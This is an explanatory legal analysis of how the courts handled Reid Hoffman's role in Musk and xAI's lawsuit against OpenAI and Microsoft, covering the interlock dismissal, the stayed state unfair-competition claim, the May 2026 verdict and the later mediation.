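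Dismissing the whole count is harder to justify on that basis. A plaintiff who wants an injunction before trial has to produce evidence, but on a motion to dismiss, a judge ordinarily assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they support a plausible claim. Gonzalez Rogers faulted the plaintiffs for presenting "no evidence" of a future interlock, then dismissed the count based on the same analysis. The count might have failed the usual test anyway, because its allegation of continuing harm was a single formulaic sentence.

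Her treatment of *TRW* is also open to question. That case began as an FTC proceeding, and unlike a private plaintiff in federal court, a government agency enforcing the law does not have to show a personal injury. She could have distinguished *TRW* for that reason alone, without suggesting that later decisions had overtaken it. On this reading, the FTC could still pursue a director who has resigned, even where a rival company could not.

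### The claim for damages

In paragraph 382 of the *First Amended Complaint* (2024), Musk and xAI also sought triple damages on this count. Federal law allows these to anyone whose business or property has been harmed by an antitrust violation. The claim concerns past harm, so it does not depend on the violation continuing. For example, a company that paid too much to a price-fixing cartel can sue after the cartel has broken up.

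Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning does not cover damages for the interlocks, which she did not discuss anywhere in the order. The sentence she quoted from *Steel Co.* is expressly about "injunctive relief", and the environmental group in that case had not asked for compensation for any loss of its own. In *Laidlaw*, the Supreme Court wrote that a plaintiff must show standing separately for each form of relief. Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless disposed of the entire count in footnote 8.

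The procedure may explain the gap. Musk's lawyers had no reason to argue about damages in their motion, which asked only for an injunction. They could have done so in opposing the motion to dismiss, but Gonzalez Rogers seems to have ruled on this count before they filed that opposition. Her March order is number 121 on the court's docket, and the opposition brief she cited in her order of 1 May is number 128.

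A damages claim against Hoffman would probably have failed anyway, because xAI had no product to lose sales on during the overlap. This is an inference, as no judge has ruled on the question. OpenAI's lawyers raised a similar problem with Musk's racketeering claim. They asked how the misuse of his donations from 2018 could have harmed xAI, "which was not launched until 2023", and Gonzalez Rogers quoted them when she dismissed that claim in May. xAI could have replied that Microsoft used Hoffman's information after xAI had started, but it would then have had to say what the information was.

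xAI would have faced another difficulty. In an antitrust case, the plaintiff's loss has to result from the harm to competition that makes the conduct illegal. If sharing a director led Microsoft and OpenAI to compete less hard with each other, a rival such as xAI would more likely have gained customers than lost them. xAI would have had to show that the two companies used the link against it. That argument would have been easier to make about Templeton, because xAI was in business for all of her eight months as an observer.

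### No decision on whether the interlock was illegal

The court never ruled on whether Hoffman broke Section 8. Gonzalez Rogers did not even decide whether Microsoft and OpenAI were competitors while he sat on both boards.

The judge held that Musk and xAI were not entitled to bring the Section 8 claim, but some later descriptions of the ruling have blurred this. A Fortune (2025) commentary published three days after the ruling said she had "definitively scotched the allegation". In April, Hoffman and Templeton told the judge that she had already rejected the claim that they violated Section 8, according to MLex's *Microsoft defendants advocate in US for dismissal from Musk's OpenAI lawsuit* (2025).

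## The state-law claim and Hoffman's part in the case after March 2025

After March 2025, the unfair-competition count was the only claim Musk and xAI had left against Hoffman. Gonzalez Rogers put it on hold without deciding whether it was valid, and no known order dismissed Hoffman from it. He was therefore probably still a defendant in early December 2026, though the claim had made no visible progress for a year and a half.

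### The April 2025 briefs

Hoffman and Templeton also asked the judge to dismiss the state claim, because it rested on the same board seats as the interlock count. According to MLex, they reminded her in a supplemental reply on 16 April that she had dismissed that count because "there was no board interlock when the [first amended complaint] was filed". The same dates applied to the state claim.

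In his own brief, filed five days earlier, Musk argued that dismissing the pair was unwarranted "despite the common factual nucleus", as MLex quotes it. He seems to have accepted that the two claims shared their facts but maintained that he had still pleaded a plausible claim under California law.

Hoffman's argument was strong against an injunction. The constitutional requirement of standing applies to every claim in federal court, including state-law claims. If Musk and xAI could not show for the federal claim that Hoffman was likely to return to OpenAI's board, they could not show it for the state claim either.

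The argument was weaker against Musk's request for restitution, which concerned money he had already lost. Gonzalez Rogers had not ruled that the interlock was legal, so Musk could still argue that it was an unlawful or unfair practice. But he would have had trouble getting any money from Hoffman. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the California Supreme Court limited restitution under Section 17200 to money or property in which the plaintiff has an ownership interest. Musk had given his donations to OpenAI, and his lawyers did not allege that Hoffman had received any of them.

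### Why the judge did not rule on the state claim

When Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused the injunction in March 2025, she offered the parties an early trial on "the core claims driving this litigation, while staying the balance", which meant pausing the other claims without deciding them. She thought the public had an interest in a quick answer about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she said the case as a whole was unlikely to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028.

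On 4 April the judge set the early trial for March 2026 and stayed the antitrust claims indefinitely, as Atkins (2025) reported in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. The early trial became Phase One, and the stayed claims were left for a possible Phase Two. The two sides then proposed different lists of claims for Phase One.

In her order of 1 May, Gonzalez Rogers adopted OpenAI's list and considered the motions to dismiss only for the claims on it. Her rulings cover 17 of the 26 counts. The other nine, Counts 9 to 17, are the antitrust and unfair-competition claims and include both counts against Hoffman. She had already dismissed Count 16, the interlock count, in March. Count 17, the unfair-competition count, went into the stayed part of the case undecided.

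Hoffman's name appears only once in the order, in the judge's list of defendants who had filed motions. None of the eight footnotes contains a ruling on him or on the unfair-competition count; they deal with matters such as the Attorney General's place in the case and a brief that former OpenAI employees wanted to submit. In context, footnote 2 applies only to the claims she dismissed in the order, which the plaintiffs could not rewrite unless she stated otherwise. Read alone, its wording that "all claims are dismissed without leave to amend" could suggest that she dismissed every claim in the case.

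At the end of the order, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that it "terminates" five items on the docket, including number 102, the motion to dismiss that Hoffman had filed with Microsoft and Templeton. This took the motion off the list of matters awaiting a decision but did not grant it. Hoffman then had neither a ruling on the state claim nor a pending motion that could lead to one.

He could presumably try again if the judge lifted the stay. She barred the parties from repeating arguments "already made and resolved" in the order, but she had not resolved his.

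### Why the second complaint still named Hoffman

The order gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend, and they filed on the last day, 22 May. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) has 21 counts instead of 26. It drops Zilis and the Attorney General but keeps both counts against Hoffman, now numbered 15 and 16.

The lawyers explained in a footnote that they had left most of the text alone because the judge's order allowed them to rewrite only the claims she had dismissed with permission to amend, which concerned racketeering and an implied duty of good faith. Otherwise they had corrected grammar and cross-references, and deleted references to dismissed claims and parties. The judge had not dismissed the unfair-competition count, so it and Hoffman stayed in the complaint.

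Their reason for keeping the interlock count, which she had dismissed in March, is less clear. They did not need to repeat it to protect a future appeal. In the same footnote, they cited *Lacey v. Maricopa County* (2012), in which the federal appeals court held that plaintiffs can still appeal a dismissed claim if they leave it out of a new complaint. They explained that they had kept another dismissed claim, for breach of an express contract, because other counts relied on its text, but they gave no such explanation for the interlock count.

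Musk and xAI brought the count together in the first complaint, but xAI brings it alone in the second. This is probably because the judge found in March that Musk had shown no antitrust injury of his own.

The lawyers may have kept the interlock count because the unfair-competition count, a state-law claim, covers Hoffman's board seats only by incorporating the other counts. Without the interlock count, they would have had to rewrite the state-law claim to keep him in it, which the judge had not allowed. The interlock count remained dismissed even though they reprinted it.

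The case then continued without Hoffman. In August 2025, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the rewritten racketeering claims but let OpenAI pursue counterclaims over Musk's $97 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets (Swift, 2025, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*). In October, OpenAI asked her to decide four claims without a trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment (OpenAI, 2025, *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment*). Hoffman was not a defendant on any of them.

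### Hoffman as evidence against Microsoft

Hoffman also mattered to a claim that Musk had not brought against him. Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in breaching their duties to him as a donor. Under California law, Musk had to show that Microsoft knew their conduct was a breach and gave them substantial help.

Musk's lawyers alleged, on information and belief, that Microsoft knew of his donations and the conditions attached to them. To support this, they pointed out in paragraph 432 of the first complaint, which became paragraph 411 of the second, that Microsoft "shared a board member with OpenAI, Inc. (i.e., Hoffman)". They added that Microsoft must have examined OpenAI's founding documents before investing $13.75 billion.

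Hoffman's two board seats are fairly good evidence that he knew Musk was a donor. The complaint lists Musk's payments, which total about $44.6 million. Musk made 30 of them, worth $8.7 million, between April 2018 and September 2020. Hoffman was on OpenAI's board during that period if he joined in March 2018. He was also a director when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm and took Microsoft's first investment.

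The board seats are weaker evidence that Hoffman knew Musk's conditions. Musk's lawyers traced those conditions to conversations and emails with Altman and Brockman that began in 2015, and to assurances the two men gave Musk in September 2017, before Hoffman joined OpenAI's board. Even if Hoffman did know the conditions, his knowledge would not automatically count as Microsoft's. Courts generally attribute a shared director's knowledge to the other company only if he had a duty to pass it on, and Hoffman also owed OpenAI a duty of confidentiality.

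Gonzalez Rogers let the aiding-and-abetting claim against Microsoft proceed in May 2025. She held that Musk had plausibly alleged that Microsoft knew of the charitable trust and helped violate it, but she did not mention Hoffman's board seats.

In the same order, the judge dismissed a claim that Microsoft had aided a fraud on Musk. The alleged false promises ran from 2015 to early 2019, and she found no relevant involvement by Microsoft before July 2019. Hoffman had joined Microsoft's board more than two years before that. If she had treated his knowledge as Microsoft's, she would have had reason to discuss the earlier period, so she does not seem to have given his board seats much weight.

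In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers sent the main dispute to trial. She wrote that Musk had "considerable evidence raising a triable issue of fact that Microsoft had actual knowledge", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. This meant that a jury could reasonably find that Microsoft knew, but she did not decide the question herself. She also rejected Musk's separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself.

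That sentence of the ruling does not identify the evidence. It is unclear whether any of it came from Hoffman's messages or testimony, or whether he testified at the trial. In closing arguments on 14 May, Musk's counsel urged the jury to find that Microsoft had aided OpenAI's breach, according to Law360's continually updated case page, *Musk v. Altman et al* (2024). Its summary of the closings does not mention Hoffman.

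### The verdict of May 2026

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. By then, Fortune (2026) reported, Musk's remaining claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, along with the related claim against Microsoft. Hoffman was not a party to the trial. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers allotted time for closing arguments to the plaintiff, the OpenAI defendants and Microsoft.

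On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and DW reports that she dismissed the claims. Fortune noted that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. They therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had knowingly helped, the issue on which Musk's lawyers had cited Hoffman's board seats.

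The verdict did not decide the state claim against Hoffman either. The jury applied a three-year limit to Musk's main claims, but claims under Section 17200 have a four-year limit. Musk sued Hoffman 20 months after Hoffman left OpenAI's board, within that limit.

The donations, the main loss Musk listed under the state claim, are a bigger problem because he made the last one in September 2020, just over four years before he added Hoffman to the suit. To recover them, he would probably have to argue that the limitations period started later. He would be making that argument after a jury found that he waited too long to bring his main claims.

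### Hoffman's status at the end of 2026

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). An appeal from the verdict would concern the claims the jury heard, none of which was against Hoffman.

Swift (2026) wrote in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that both sides had turned to the possibility of a second trial on the stayed claims. Gonzalez Rogers had said that one lesson of the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". That hurts Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft suppressed competition. It might have helped the interlock claim, which requires the two companies to be competitors, but testimony about the industry in 2026 proves little about the years before March 2023.

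On 1 July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, thought the order could lead to a hearing for the antitrust claims but doubted the claims were strong enough to succeed.

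The unfair-competition count against Hoffman falls within that assignment unless Musk and xAI have already dropped it. They could have dropped it in a short filing that no news outlet reported, and only a check of the full docket would rule that out. The mediation is the latest known step in the case that could affect him, and its outcome is not public.

There is also no known final judgment or appeal on the interlock count. A judge who dismisses one claim among many can ordinarily revise that decision until the whole case ends, and the losing side usually has to wait until then to appeal. xAI may still be able to challenge the March 2025 dismissal.
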